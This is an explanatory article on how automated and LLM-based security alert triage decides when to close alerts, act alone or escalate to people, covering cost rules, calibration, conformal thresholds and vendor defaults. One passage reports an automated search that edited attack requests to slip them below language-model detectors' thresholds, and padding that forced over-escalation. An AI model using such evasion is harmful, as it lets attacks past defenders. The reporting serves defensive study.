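# Escalation thresholds in automated incident response: who sets them and how they can be checked

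## What does an escalation threshold decide?

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and repairing a security breach or a service failure. It usually starts with an alert, an automated notice that something may be wrong. Most alerts are harmless, so the first step is triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, used to do this by hand. Software now makes a growing share of triage decisions, and the newest kind is an agent that runs on a large language model and searches the logs for evidence before deciding.

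An escalation threshold is the condition that determines which decisions an automated incident response system makes alone and which it must pass on to a person. It can be a number on a settings page, a rule in a policy document, or a tendency that a model picked up in training and that nobody wrote down.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves a computing asset, such as a login attempt. An adverse event has a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks a law or a security policy. The guide reserves "escalation" for adding resources or time to a case, and uses "elevation" for bringing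 in higher management. Researchers on alert triage instead use "escalate" to mean passing a case to a person, or to a more senior person, for a decision.

### One login, from detection to closure

Suppose an employee's account signs in at two in the morning from a laptop the company has no record of. Real products and procedures cover each step of this invented case.

Incident response starts with detection. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that watches logins to corporate accounts, has a detection for "unfamiliar sign-in properties". Microsoft grades the risk as low, medium or high, and describes the grade as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. A company can set a policy that requires a second proof of identity at a chosen grade, so one threshold may have taken effect before anyone in the SOC hears of the login. Microsoft's system can also dismiss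 the risk automatically, with the note "AI confirmed sign-in safe". An unfamiliar login may just be the user on a new laptop, and *Unfamiliar Sign-In Properties* (Morowczynski and Lee, 2023), a published detection rule for the same signal, lists a change of device among the known false positives.

If the alert has not been filtered out, triage begins. The software company Elastic describes how its own security team triages tens of thousands of alerts a month. Fixed database queries run before any AI does. If an alert includes a network address, up to 16 queries check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. One of them looks for a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours through Okta, an identity provider. If it finds one, the workflow closes the alert. The published query matches the address but does not check the user, which is sensible for an office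 network but riskier for a hotel, where an employee and a stranger share a connection.

If none of the queries matches the night-time login, Elastic's workflow collects material from more than 20 sources, including the user's login locations and devices over the past week, the user's role and assigned workstation, and other alerts from the past three days. An agent reads this material and returns a verdict (true or false positive) with a confidence (high or low). The workflow closes the alert only if the verdict is false positive with high confidence. Any other alert becomes a case, which more agents investigate and an analyst can open. This is the **closing gate**, the point where the system either closes an alert or sends it to a person.

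The evidence at this stage is mostly routine sign-in details. In the investigation guide for *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, Elastic tells analysts to check the country and network operator behind the IP address, the operating system, the browser, and the application that made the connection. The investigation would end there if the employee had logged in from their home town on a newly issued laptop, but it would continue if the login came through an anonymising service in another country.

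Suppose it was the anonymising service. How to contain the damage then depends on the evidence. Entradiff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists the options as of August 2026. If the detection involves a compromised password, Microsoft's service prompts the user for a secure password change and then revokes the earlier sessions. For a passwordless account without a compromised password, it revokes the sessions and asks the user to sign in again. If Microsoft's threat intelligence finds that an attacker added a device to the account, the service disables the device. The **action gate** is the point where a system either carries out such a step or asks for approval. A mistake at this point affects someone other than the analyst. For example, an employee who really was working at two in the morning loses her session, possibly in the middle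 of important work.

The **notification gate** is the point where the organisation must report an incident to management, customers or an authority. Whether the night-time login gets that far depends on what the intruder reached. Nelson and colleagues want notifications to follow the laws for the organisation's sector and locations, and contact with regulators and police to depend on criteria in the response plan and on management approval. So people make this decision by default, but only for cases that reach them. If the system wrongly closes the alert at triage, the alert never reaches the other two gates, so nobody revokes a session or considers whether to tell the customers.

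Once the account is safe and the reports have gone out, the response team closes the case with a record of what happened.

IT operations has the same structure. If a web service becomes slow, an agent could treat the slowdown as a passing spike and close the alert (closing gate). It could also restart the service. Microsoft's *Run modes*, documentation for an agent that looks after cloud services, gives an example in which the agent proposes to restart a production service, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers Approve and Deny buttons. In autonomous mode, it restarts a service first and reports afterwards. That choice of mode is the action gate. Telling customers about an outage belongs to the notification gate, and a control on one gate may not cover the other. *Run modes* explains that the approval buttons apply to infrastructure operations, while the agent sends emails and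 chat messages on its own reasoning unless the customer adds separate rules.

One large difference between the two settings is that users tend to notice a failing service and complain, while an intruder tries not to be noticed.

### Two errors and how to count them

A system at the closing gate can close a real incident, which is a miss (false negative), or send a harmless alert to a person, which is a false alarm (false positive). The invented counts below describe a day with 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real incidents.

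| | Sent to a person | Closed by the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless alert | 84 (false alarms) | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real incidents that the system closed, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The review load is the share of all alerts that go to people, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Both figures are needed because a system could avoid all misses at this gate by sending every alert to a person, or avoid all review load by closing every alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report both for the language-model agents they test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

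Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that closed every alert unread would score higher than the one in the table. It would handle 980 of 1,000 alerts correctly, compared with 912, but it would miss every incident that needed escalation.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the system in the table reported 99.9% confidence in each of its 900 closures. With good calibration, about one closure would be a miss. There are four, so the system is right about 99.6% of the time and overlooks more than four times as many incidents as its stated confidence implies. Many products report only a word such as "high", and nobody can check its calibration until someone says what frequency the word stands for.

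None of these measures covers attacks that trigger no detection rule, because even the miss rate counts only real incidents that raised an alert. Organisations can add to these undetected attacks by switching off rules. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners, found that 40% had switched off a detection rule, or might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. (Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work.) Switching off a rule reduces the review load without making the measured miss rate look worse.

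The two errors also differ in who finds out about them. A false alarm goes to an analyst, who spends half an hour on it, marks it harmless, and complains to whoever maintains the rule if the same thing happens every night. A miss generates no complaint, and Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. In the table, four of the 900 closed alerts are misses, or one in 225, and they carry the same label as the 896 correct closures.

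Some missed incidents surface later, when the intruder trips another alarm or an employee notices something odd and calls the help desk. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the annual survey by the security training organisation SANS, 77% of the practitioners who responded named user reports as a trigger for a response. Kohgadai found that 60% of respondents had seen an alert that they ignored or never investigated turn out to be material, meaning that it put customer data or operations at risk. As far as one can tell from the survey's wording, those were mostly failures of human attention. The figure includes only cases that surfaced, because respondents could not report incidents they never learned about.

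This lopsided feedback creates pressure to close more alerts, because every false alarm gives somebody a reason to do so, while most of the evidence for closing fewer goes unseen. The usual statistics don't reveal that evidence either. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most widely reported SOC metric for ten years running, and 70% of respondents cite it. If a system starts closing real incidents, that number falls, just as it would in a quiet month.

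### Why organisations automate the gate

The case for letting a machine close alerts, despite errors that nobody sees, begins with what happens if it doesn't.

The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for a 2026 report. According to CIO Dive, the average organisation receives 4,330 security alerts a day and investigates 37% of them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) adds that seven people handle this volume. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 229 investigated alerts per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Probably "investigate" often means a glance, and the averages blend very different organisations. Kohgadai's respondents report far lower volumes, with a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean near 1,000, but still leave 28% uninvestigated on average.

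Hiring does not close a gap of that size. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts who never took a break. Vendors paid for this paper and for the Ponemon survey, which the AI company Crogl commissioned. Such firms gain from alarming numbers, so the exact volumes deserve some suspicion, but all of the sources report that many alerts get no human attention. An organisation that investigates 37% of its alerts already has a closing gate, which depends on staff hours and on an alert's place in the queue.

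Sending more alerts to the same people tends to make them stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is well known from hospitals and control rooms. In June 2009 a train on the Washington Metro ran into a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The control system had been issuing about 8,000 alerts a week about such circuits, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that alarms at that rate would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Unnecessary escalations can therefore lead to missed incidents when people have to review them. A system that escalates almost everything misses few incidents itself, but the overloaded people who receive its cases miss some of the incidents it escalated.

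Another argument is speed, which applies to the action gate at least as much as to the closing gate. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first system they entered to another, an interval known as "breakout time". In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up (the median is 23), and the median investigation then takes about 45 minutes more. On those figures, a typical intruder has reached a second system before the analyst reaches a verdict. Elastic claims that its agents cut a 30-minute investigation to under three. But the fastest breakout CrowdStrike observed took 27 seconds, and a quick verdict won't stop an intruder that fast if containment then has to wait for human approval.

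Automated triage predates language models. The oldest thresholds were fixed alarm limits, such as a set number of failed logins or a disk that is 90% full. Researchers then built systems that learn what normal logs look like and score departures from it, that group related events, or that trace cause and effect between them. Playbooks, which are scripts that run a set sequence of steps for a given type of alert, automated the response. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, a report on a vendor's announcement, describes playbooks as fixed decision trees that fail when events depart from the script. Tsegai and colleagues see a similar limit in the learned systems, because the analysis follows a set procedure and the system cannot gather more evidence when the first batch is inconclusive. Agents can do this, and in Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*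 the same symptom may lead an agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another, depending on what the investigation found. This flexibility means that nobody can read the threshold from a configuration file any more, as they could with a disk limit.

Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, published in June 2026, found that 79% use AI or machine learning tools in their SOC, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions without approval, and no respondent grants it full autonomy. About 57% still have a person review every verdict before closure. AI may shorten those teams' work on each alert, but it doesn't reduce the number of verdicts they review.

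## Where should the threshold lie?

Letting a system close alerts without human review saves work but risks missing real incidents. The usual way to set the threshold is to weigh the work saved against the harm from missed incidents.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real incident, c_r the cost of having a person review it, and c_m the cost of a miss. Escalating costs c_r whatever the alert turns out to be. Closing costs nothing if the alert is harmless and c_m if it is real, which comes to p × c_m on average. Closing is therefore cheaper only when p × c_m is less than c_r, or in other words when

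p < c_r / c_m

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every real incident and that c_m includes only the harm a review would have prevented. If an intrusion costs $60,000 when the system closes the alert and $10,000 when an analyst catches it, c_m is $50,000.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the same rule for any agent that can either act on its own prediction or ask a person. Asking has a labour cost c_l, and a wrong action has an error cost c_w. Theorem 1 shows that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the agent minimises expected cost by acting only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c_l/c_w. Closing an alert means acting on the prediction that it is harmless, which is right with probability 1 − p. With c_r as the labour cost and c_m as the error cost, the agent should close the alert only when 1 − p is at least 1 − c_r/c_m, which is the same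 as p being at most c_r/c_m.

Chow worked out this idea long before automated triage, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an unclear input (the reject option). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system answers "yes" when the probability is above 1 − c, "no" when it is below c, and declines in between. A closing gate needs only the lower cut-off, because alerts that are almost certainly incidents go to a person, just as uncertain ones do.

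Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave each combination of decision and truth its own cost. Applied to alerts, his threshold is the extra cost of escalating a harmless alert, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of closing a real one. The first cost is c_r, and the second is c_m − c_r because escalating the real incident would also have required a review. They add up to c_m, so the threshold is again c_r/c_m. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. For the same reason, it can be right to escalate an alert that is almost certainly harmless.

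### What a confidence level implies

Suppose a review costs $25 and a missed incident costs $50,000. The system should then close an alert without review only if the chance of a real incident is below 25/50,000, or 0.05%.

A rule that closes alerts at 90% confidence accepts up to a 10% chance of a real incident. That would be right if a miss cost only ten reviews, or $250. If a miss really costs $50,000, closing an alert at the edge of this rule saves $25 and loses $5,000 on average. The same arithmetic works for any confidence level:

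| System closes at | Accepted chance of a real incident | Implied cost of a miss | With a $25 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10 reviews | $250 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 reviews | $2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 reviews | $25,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 2,000 reviews | $50,000 |

On the invented day with 1,000 alerts, 20 were real, so an alert picked at random had a 2% chance of being an incident. To lower that chance to 0.05%, the system needs evidence about 41 times more likely to appear with a harmless alert than with a real one. At these prices, the day's four misses cost $200,000, while reviewing all 900 closed alerts would have cost $22,500.

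The probability in the rule must also fit the mix of alerts the organisation receives. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, adjust the scores of web attack detectors on data weighted half to attacks and half to harmless requests. They note that if only one request in a thousand is an attack, a score of 0.9 on that scale means about a 0.9% probability of an attack. Elkan's formula corrects for this difference if only the proportion of attacks has changed.

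### When the stated confidence is wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show in their Theorem 2 that a model that overstates its probability of being right by a constant amount μ behaves as if its threshold were lower by μ, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

A small bias in a model's confidence matters a lot when the threshold is near 100%. With a threshold of 99.95%, a model that is overconfident by one percentage point closes alerts whenever its true probability of being right is at least 98.95%. It therefore accepts up to a 1.05% chance of a real incident, 21 times the intended limit. A model that is underconfident by one point never reaches 99.95%, so it closes nothing. The same bias would matter far less at a threshold of 75%, which is the right threshold when an error is four times as bad as asking. The bias can also be much larger than one point,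 as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured gaps of tens of points in some models.

A constant bias can be corrected once someone has measured it, but a detector's bias can vary with the type of attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained detectors on some families of web attack and left one family out. One detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT, was close to calibrated on the families used in training. The researchers then tested it on the omitted family, path traversal, in which a request tries to read files outside the website's own folders. Across ten training runs, the detector gave between 37% and 60% of these requests a less than 5% probability of being an attack. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also send many harmless requests to reviewers.

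*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, found that Chow's single cut-off is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each class. This helps if someone knows which classes the model gets wrong, but nobody knows that for a new kind of attack.

### One number for every case

Even with perfect probabilities, a single threshold is wrong for most alerts because the cost of a miss varies. If a review costs $25 and a missed intrusion costs $500 on a test machine and $5 million on a payroll database, the threshold should be 5% for the test machine and 0.0005% for the database. A global threshold of 0.05% would send people test-machine alerts that aren't worth reading. It would also close database alerts with a risk up to 100 times the database threshold.

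*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates Chow's rule with a review cost that depends on the case, but *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, found that most of the literature assumes a constant one. Elkan's example of card payments shows how much the threshold can vary with the amount. In his figures, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. The free machine learning library scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the cut-off with the lowest business cost, as defined by the user, and its documentation applies the method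 to card payments of different sizes.

At the action gate, the threshold depends largely on how easily someone can undo a mistake. Suppose asking for approval costs $25. If wrongly ending an employee's session costs $100 in lost time, the system should act without approval only when it is at least 75% confident. If wrongly wiping the employee's laptop costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%. At 90% confidence, the system may therefore end the session but needs approval to wipe the laptop.

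### When reviewers or time run short

The cost rule assumes that an organisation can always buy another review for $25. If a team can read only 100 alerts a day, its best policy is to rank the alerts by expected loss (p × c_m) and review the top 100. The threshold is then the expected loss of the 100th alert, which changes from day to day.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that this policy has the same form as the cost rule. An organisation can put a price on review, cap the error rate among automated decisions, or fix the share of cases it automates. In each case the best strategy is to rank cases by expected loss and review those above a cutoff; only the cutoff differs. The expected loss at the cutoff also shows the cost of being short-staffed. If the 101st alert has an expected loss of $400, one more $25 review would prevent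 $400 of damage on average, which is a good argument for hiring.

Reviewing a fixed number of alerts makes some calibration errors harmless, because only the order of the alerts matters, but it gives no control over the miss rate. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a very large technology company and measured how many attacks different detection pipelines found within a daily limit on false alarms. Matching events against known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 a day, the same method found 1%. A pipeline that combined weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% with a limit of ten a day. When the simulated fleet became ten times larger, even the better methods found only half as large a share of the attacks within the limit. Canale assumed complete logs,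 so real results would probably be worse.

Kisielewicz and colleagues found a similar effect with Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. With a limit of 5% on the share of harmless requests escalated, both models escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. With a limit of 0.1%, Jev escalated between 82% and 97% and Clef between 68% and 91%. Both models may have seen these public attacks in training. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, the 5% limit means 50,000 reviews and the 0.1% limit means 1,000. An attacker can also push a service past its limit on purpose. When the researchers padded harmless requests with meaningless parameters, Clef escalated 97% of them.

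Waiting for a person has a cost as well. Suppose a system is deciding whether to disable an account. Let q be the probability that an intruder controls the account, and d the damage the intruder would do while the system waits for approval. Acting at once costs (1 − q) × c_w on average, and asking costs c_l + q × d. Acting is cheaper when

q > (c_w − c_l) / (c_w + d)

If waiting does no damage, the formula reduces to the earlier rule. If asking an approver costs $25 and wrongly disabling an account costs $1,000, the system should act alone only when the probability of an intrusion is above 97.5%. If the intruder would do $10,000 of damage during the wait, the threshold drops to about 9%. Such damage is plausible, since a typical intruder reaches a second system before an analyst decides whether the alert is real. The formula assumes that acting at once prevents the damage and that the approver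 always decides correctly.

At the closing gate, delay can raise the threshold c_r/c_m. If most of the harm is done by the time an analyst opens the alert, a review prevents little, so c_m shrinks. A slow queue therefore becomes a reason to close more alerts, although shortening the queue would do more good. Extra machine analysis takes time too. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) describes long written reasoning as the most accurate approach to triage but too slow for triage's time limits.

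### Choosing a threshold by its error rate

People who can't agree on what a miss costs may still agree on a tolerable miss rate, such as 5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general procedure that turns such a target into a threshold. At a closing gate it would work as follows:

1. Collect n past alerts that people have confirmed as real incidents, and record the model's score for each.
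2. For each candidate threshold, count the incidents that the system would have closed. Call this number k.
3. Choose the threshold that closes the most alerts while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) at or below the target.

The added 1 counts the next incident as a miss. This guarantees at most a 5% probability that the system closes the next real incident, averaged over the calibration samples the organisation might have drawn. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although a poor model will escalate many incidents to meet the target.

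With 99 labelled incidents and a 5% target, the chosen threshold can miss at most four of them. With 19, it cannot miss any. With fewer than 19, no threshold that lets the system close incidents can qualify on this evidence, so the system must escalate everything. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled incidents, which few organisations are likely to have. The incidents they have may also be the easy ones, because an incident that everybody overlooked never gets a label.

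The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular threshold can do worse than its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on medical images with a target of missing at most 10% of the diseased area. With 1,000 labelled images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

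Li (2026) applied the method to security alerts in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*. Six language models had to name the attack technique behind each alert or pass the alert to an analyst. Li set the threshold using 200 labelled alerts. In 65 of 72 combinations of model, dataset and target, the rate of wrong automated answers stayed within the target on all five random splits. At the 5% target, the models correctly handled an average of 83.4% of alerts without a person. But all the alerts were real attacks, so the experiment does not show how well the method separates attacks from harmless activity.

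A system that escalated every alert would meet any limit on wrong automated answers, so Li also sets a minimum share of alerts that the system must decide alone. If wrong automated answers make up at most 5% of all alerts and the system decides at least 80% of alerts, at most 6.25% of its decisions are wrong.

The original method needs an error measure that never gets worse as the threshold becomes stricter. The miss rate has this property, but the share of closures that are wrong does not, because closing fewer alerts can raise that share. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for measures without this property, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the approach to choosing an agent's actions.

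A harder problem for security is that future incidents have to resemble the labelled ones. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would not change their statistics. New software, a reorganisation or a new attack can break this assumption. For the ModernBERT detector, Kisielewicz and colleagues set a conformal threshold that should close at most 5% of attacks without escalation. It closed exactly the same requests as a threshold allowed to escalate 1% of harmless traffic. Even a threshold allowed to escalate 5% of harmless traffic closed about 45% of the unfamiliar path traversal attacks, so the conformal threshold must have closed at least that share, roughly nine times its intended limit.

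Attackers can also adapt their requests to the threshold. In the same study, an automated search edited attack requests and tracked how Jev's probability changed. It got 43% of the attacks below the threshold within 300 queries each. Jev's answers vary between calls, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, Jev escalated them 60% of the time. Clef's answers don't vary, so the 26% of attacks that got past it would get past it again.

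### Nobody knows what a miss costs

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody can say how much a missed incident will cost. Most missed incidents may do little harm, but one might ruin the company. Some harms also have no natural equivalent in analyst hours, and Franc and colleagues concede that the cost model is difficult to use when errors and reviews are measured in different units.

Any threshold implies a cost for a missed incident, equal to the cost of a review divided by the accepted chance of a real incident. Closing alerts at 90% confidence accepts a 10% chance of a real incident, so if a review costs $25, the implied cost of a miss is $250. A manager who doesn't know what an average breach costs can still judge whether $250 is absurd. A rough range is often enough to check a threshold. If a miss costs between $5,000 and $5 million, the threshold for a $25 review should lie between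 0.5% and 0.0005%, so closing at 90% confidence is wrong anywhere in that range.

The prompt that Tsegai and colleagues give their final decision-making agent describes a missed attack as "substantially" worse than a needless escalation. If that means five times as bad, the agent may close alerts that have less than a 20% chance of being real incidents. If it means 5,000 times as bad, the limit is 0.02%. Because the prompt gives no number, the model has to choose a threshold somewhere in between.

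Readers can at least criticize an explicit estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of automated moderation of online content, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the revenue the company would lose as customers leave. By their estimate, an error costs only about 1.6 times as much as a review. Someone who thinks the estimate should include harm to the people who see the content can argue for a higher error cost and calculate how far the threshold would move.

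This reply doesn't work for a verbal label such as "high confidence", which doesn't specify a frequency. And where the number of reviewers is fixed, the implied trade-off between misses and reviews may reflect staffing more than anyone's view of the harm. A team with time to review 100 alerts a day may have to close some with a 10% chance of being real, even though nobody there believes that missing a real incident is only as bad as doing ten reviews. Whoever decided how many analysts to hire has to defend that trade-off.

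## Who sets the thresholds?

A security manager who tells an AI system to close alerts at "high confidence" makes only part of the decision. The company that trained the model influenced how readily the model reports high confidence, and the company that sells the product chose the default settings. Some organisations also hire an outside firm to run the system. Legislators decide which incidents a company must report, and how fast.

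Vendors tend to say that customers are in charge. When the security company SentinelOne extended its Purple AI agent in August 2026, its chief product officer said that teams "decide exactly where Purple AI is permitted to execute autonomously", Help Net Security reported. The documentation of comparable products mostly supports this claim for repairs and containment. Customers have less say over which alerts an agent closes, because that also depends on a model and a confidence scale that they don't own.

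### The model's developer and the product vendor

Training affects how likely a model is to classify an alert as harmless. The developer controls the training but rarely sees how the model performs in use. Amazon Web Services, for example, states that its DevOps Agent, which investigates service failures, does not use customers' content to train models. That protects customers' data, but it also means a developer may never learn of its model's mistakes.

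Sometimes the threshold is learned from analysts' past decisions. CrowdStrike built its triage product, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, on years of decisions by the analysts of its own managed security service. The product probably closes the kinds of alerts those analysts considered too minor to pass on. CrowdStrike claims over 98% accuracy, measured against the same team's decisions, but this comparison cannot reveal incidents the team missed. High accuracy is also easy to reach when nearly all alerts are harmless. Google's *Be one step ahead*, which announces a triage agent, describes a similar comparison of the agent's verdicts with those of the company's Mandiant security experts and of users.

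The vendor writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every alert. A vague word in those instructions can change the threshold considerably, as "substantially" did in the prompt that Tsegai and colleagues used.

The vendor usually picks the model as well. Customers of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud services running, can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but Microsoft manages the version, according to its *Model Provider Selection*. The agent also sends different kinds of task to different models from the chosen provider. So the model can change without any change in the settings the customer sees.

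Suppose a company automatically closes alerts that its model labels "high confidence". The old model gave that label to 900 of 1,000 alerts a day, and a new version gives it to 930. The review load falls from 100 alerts to 70, although nobody has changed the rule. Somebody has to read the extra 30 closed alerts to find out whether closing them was harmless, even though the smaller review load looks like an improvement.

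Organisations that build their own agents can avoid this by fixing the model version. On Microsoft's cloud, they choose an upgrade policy for each model they deploy. One option, "auto-update to default", replaces the model within two weeks of a change in Microsoft's default version, according to Microsoft's *Working with models*. Software libraries also set default models. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building agents, announced in *Default model IDs refreshed across providers* (2026) that agents without a fixed model would now run on newer ones. It advised developers who depended on a model's specific behaviour to name the version.

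### Defaults in five products

The table draws on vendors' documentation and, for Purple AI, on announcements and press reports.

| Product | What it does alone by default | What the customer can change | Model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Carries out repairs under a new incident response plan | Review or autonomous mode for each plan | OpenAI or Anthropic, with the version chosen by Microsoft |
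| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | Closes alerts that it judges to be false positives | Which types of alert it handles | Not named |
| Google Triage and Investigation Agent | Investigates and gives a verdict | Which alerts it investigates, and which verdicts close an alert | Gemini |
| SentinelOne Purple AI | Investigates and responds, once switched on | Where it may act alone (vendor's claim) | Claude, GPT and SentinelOne's own models |
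| AWS DevOps Agent | Investigates and proposes repairs | Whether it may make changes, each with approval | Unnamed models from Amazon's Bedrock service |

Azure SRE Agent has two conflicting defaults. Microsoft sets the agent as a whole to review mode, in which a person must approve each infrastructure change. But a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a certain kind of incident, starts in autonomous mode. A plan's own setting overrides the general one, so an administrator who checks only the general setting could see "review" while the agent restarts servers without approval.

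Microsoft's advice is also inconsistent. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, but its *Incident Response Plans*, documentation for the same agent, recommends autonomous mode for the most urgent outages and review mode for less severe alerts. It does, however, suggest starting every new plan in review mode. Both recommendations are defensible because waiting for approval does more harm during a serious outage, which lowers the confidence needed to act, but a wrong repair to a production database also does more harm than one to a test server. A customer has to weigh these harms using its own figures.

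In either mode, Microsoft blocks the agent from deleting anything, and the agent cannot modify a resource that the customer has locked as read-only. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, a standard user may request an action, but only an administrator of the agent may approve it.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent decides whether to close security alerts. It handles emails that employees report as phishing and, in a preview version, some cloud and identity alerts. A customer's security administrator can pause the agent or switch alert types on and off, but Microsoft describes no setting that lets the customer choose how confident the agent must be before it closes an alert.

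Analysts can move this gate without changing a setting. If an analyst disagrees with a verdict on an email, she can explain why in plain language, preview the lesson the agent draws from it, and save that lesson. The agent then applies it to similar emails. If she teaches the agent that a supplier's file-sharing messages are legitimate and attackers later break into the supplier's mailboxes, the agent may be more likely to close reports of the attackers' messages. A security administrator can review and reject individual lessons.

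Google leaves the rule for closing alerts to the customer. Its agent returns a verdict and a confidence level, and the customer writes a playbook that acts on them. The example in Google's *Agentic Automation* closes an alert only if the verdict is false positive with high confidence, and sends false positives with low or medium confidence to an analyst. The customer writes this threshold, but Google decides what counts as "high". According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent also ends an investigation after the initial assessment if it classifies the alert as low risk. Alerts beyond the agent's usage limit are neither queued nor automatically analysed, so the customer needs a separate rule for them.

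Purple AI investigates an alert when the threat crosses a threshold, but press reports of the feature's launch in June 2026 differ on where that threshold comes from. techpartner.news' *SentinelOne opens Purple AI agentic investigation to all customers* calls it "defined", and Techzine's *SentinelOne launches Purple AI Agentic Investigation for customers* calls it "preset". Hwang's *SentinelOne applies autonomous threat investigation to Purple AI* says the customer sets it. SentinelOne advertised the investigations as "zero-configuration". These descriptions are compatible if the product comes with a threshold that customers may change, but in that case many customers will probably keep the default. The default matters because the agent conducts more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, according to a SentinelOne claim reported by Help Net Security.

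AWS DevOps Agent has the most restrictive action gate of the five. It could not repair anything until AWS added the ability on 25 August 2026, and customers have to enable it in two places. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the agent proposed adding a missing route, waited for him to press Approve, and fixed the fault. In the other, it diagnosed a missing firewall rule but could not restore it because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions, even though Takayama's permissions allowed it. AWS also refuses some operations, including deleting resources and changing the limits on the agent's own permissions, even when the customer's permissions allow them and a person approves.

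Here the customer can make the gate stricter but cannot loosen it beyond what AWS allows. AWS may also write the permissions. It created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for approved changes, in June 2026 and edited it in August. Customers who attach this policy instead of writing their own also get AWS's later edits.

Other vendors have chosen differently. Splunk's triage agent gives recommendations but never changes an alert's fields, so closing the alert is left to the analyst. By contrast, a new agent on HiveMQ's platform for factory agents carries out every action without approval, according to the company's *Set Human Oversight*. Customers can add approval steps and set a confidence threshold, such as 0.95. If nobody answers an approval request within five minutes, the agent goes ahead by default.

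### Who hears about a change

Vendors can also change which alerts reach the closing gate. Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, has built-in "tuning rules" that resolve or reclassify alerts before an analyst sees them. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced six new rules for low-priority alerts from laptops and servers. Customers had ten days to opt out before the rules took effect. Some of the alerts that match these rules no longer create incidents.

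On 1 September, Microsoft (2026) announced that from 12 October 2026 a new rule will keep alerts about sensitive data leaving the organisation out of Defender's incident queue unless an administrator disables it. The data will stay searchable, and the alerts will remain in a separate Microsoft product, but a team that works only from the incident queue will stop seeing them.

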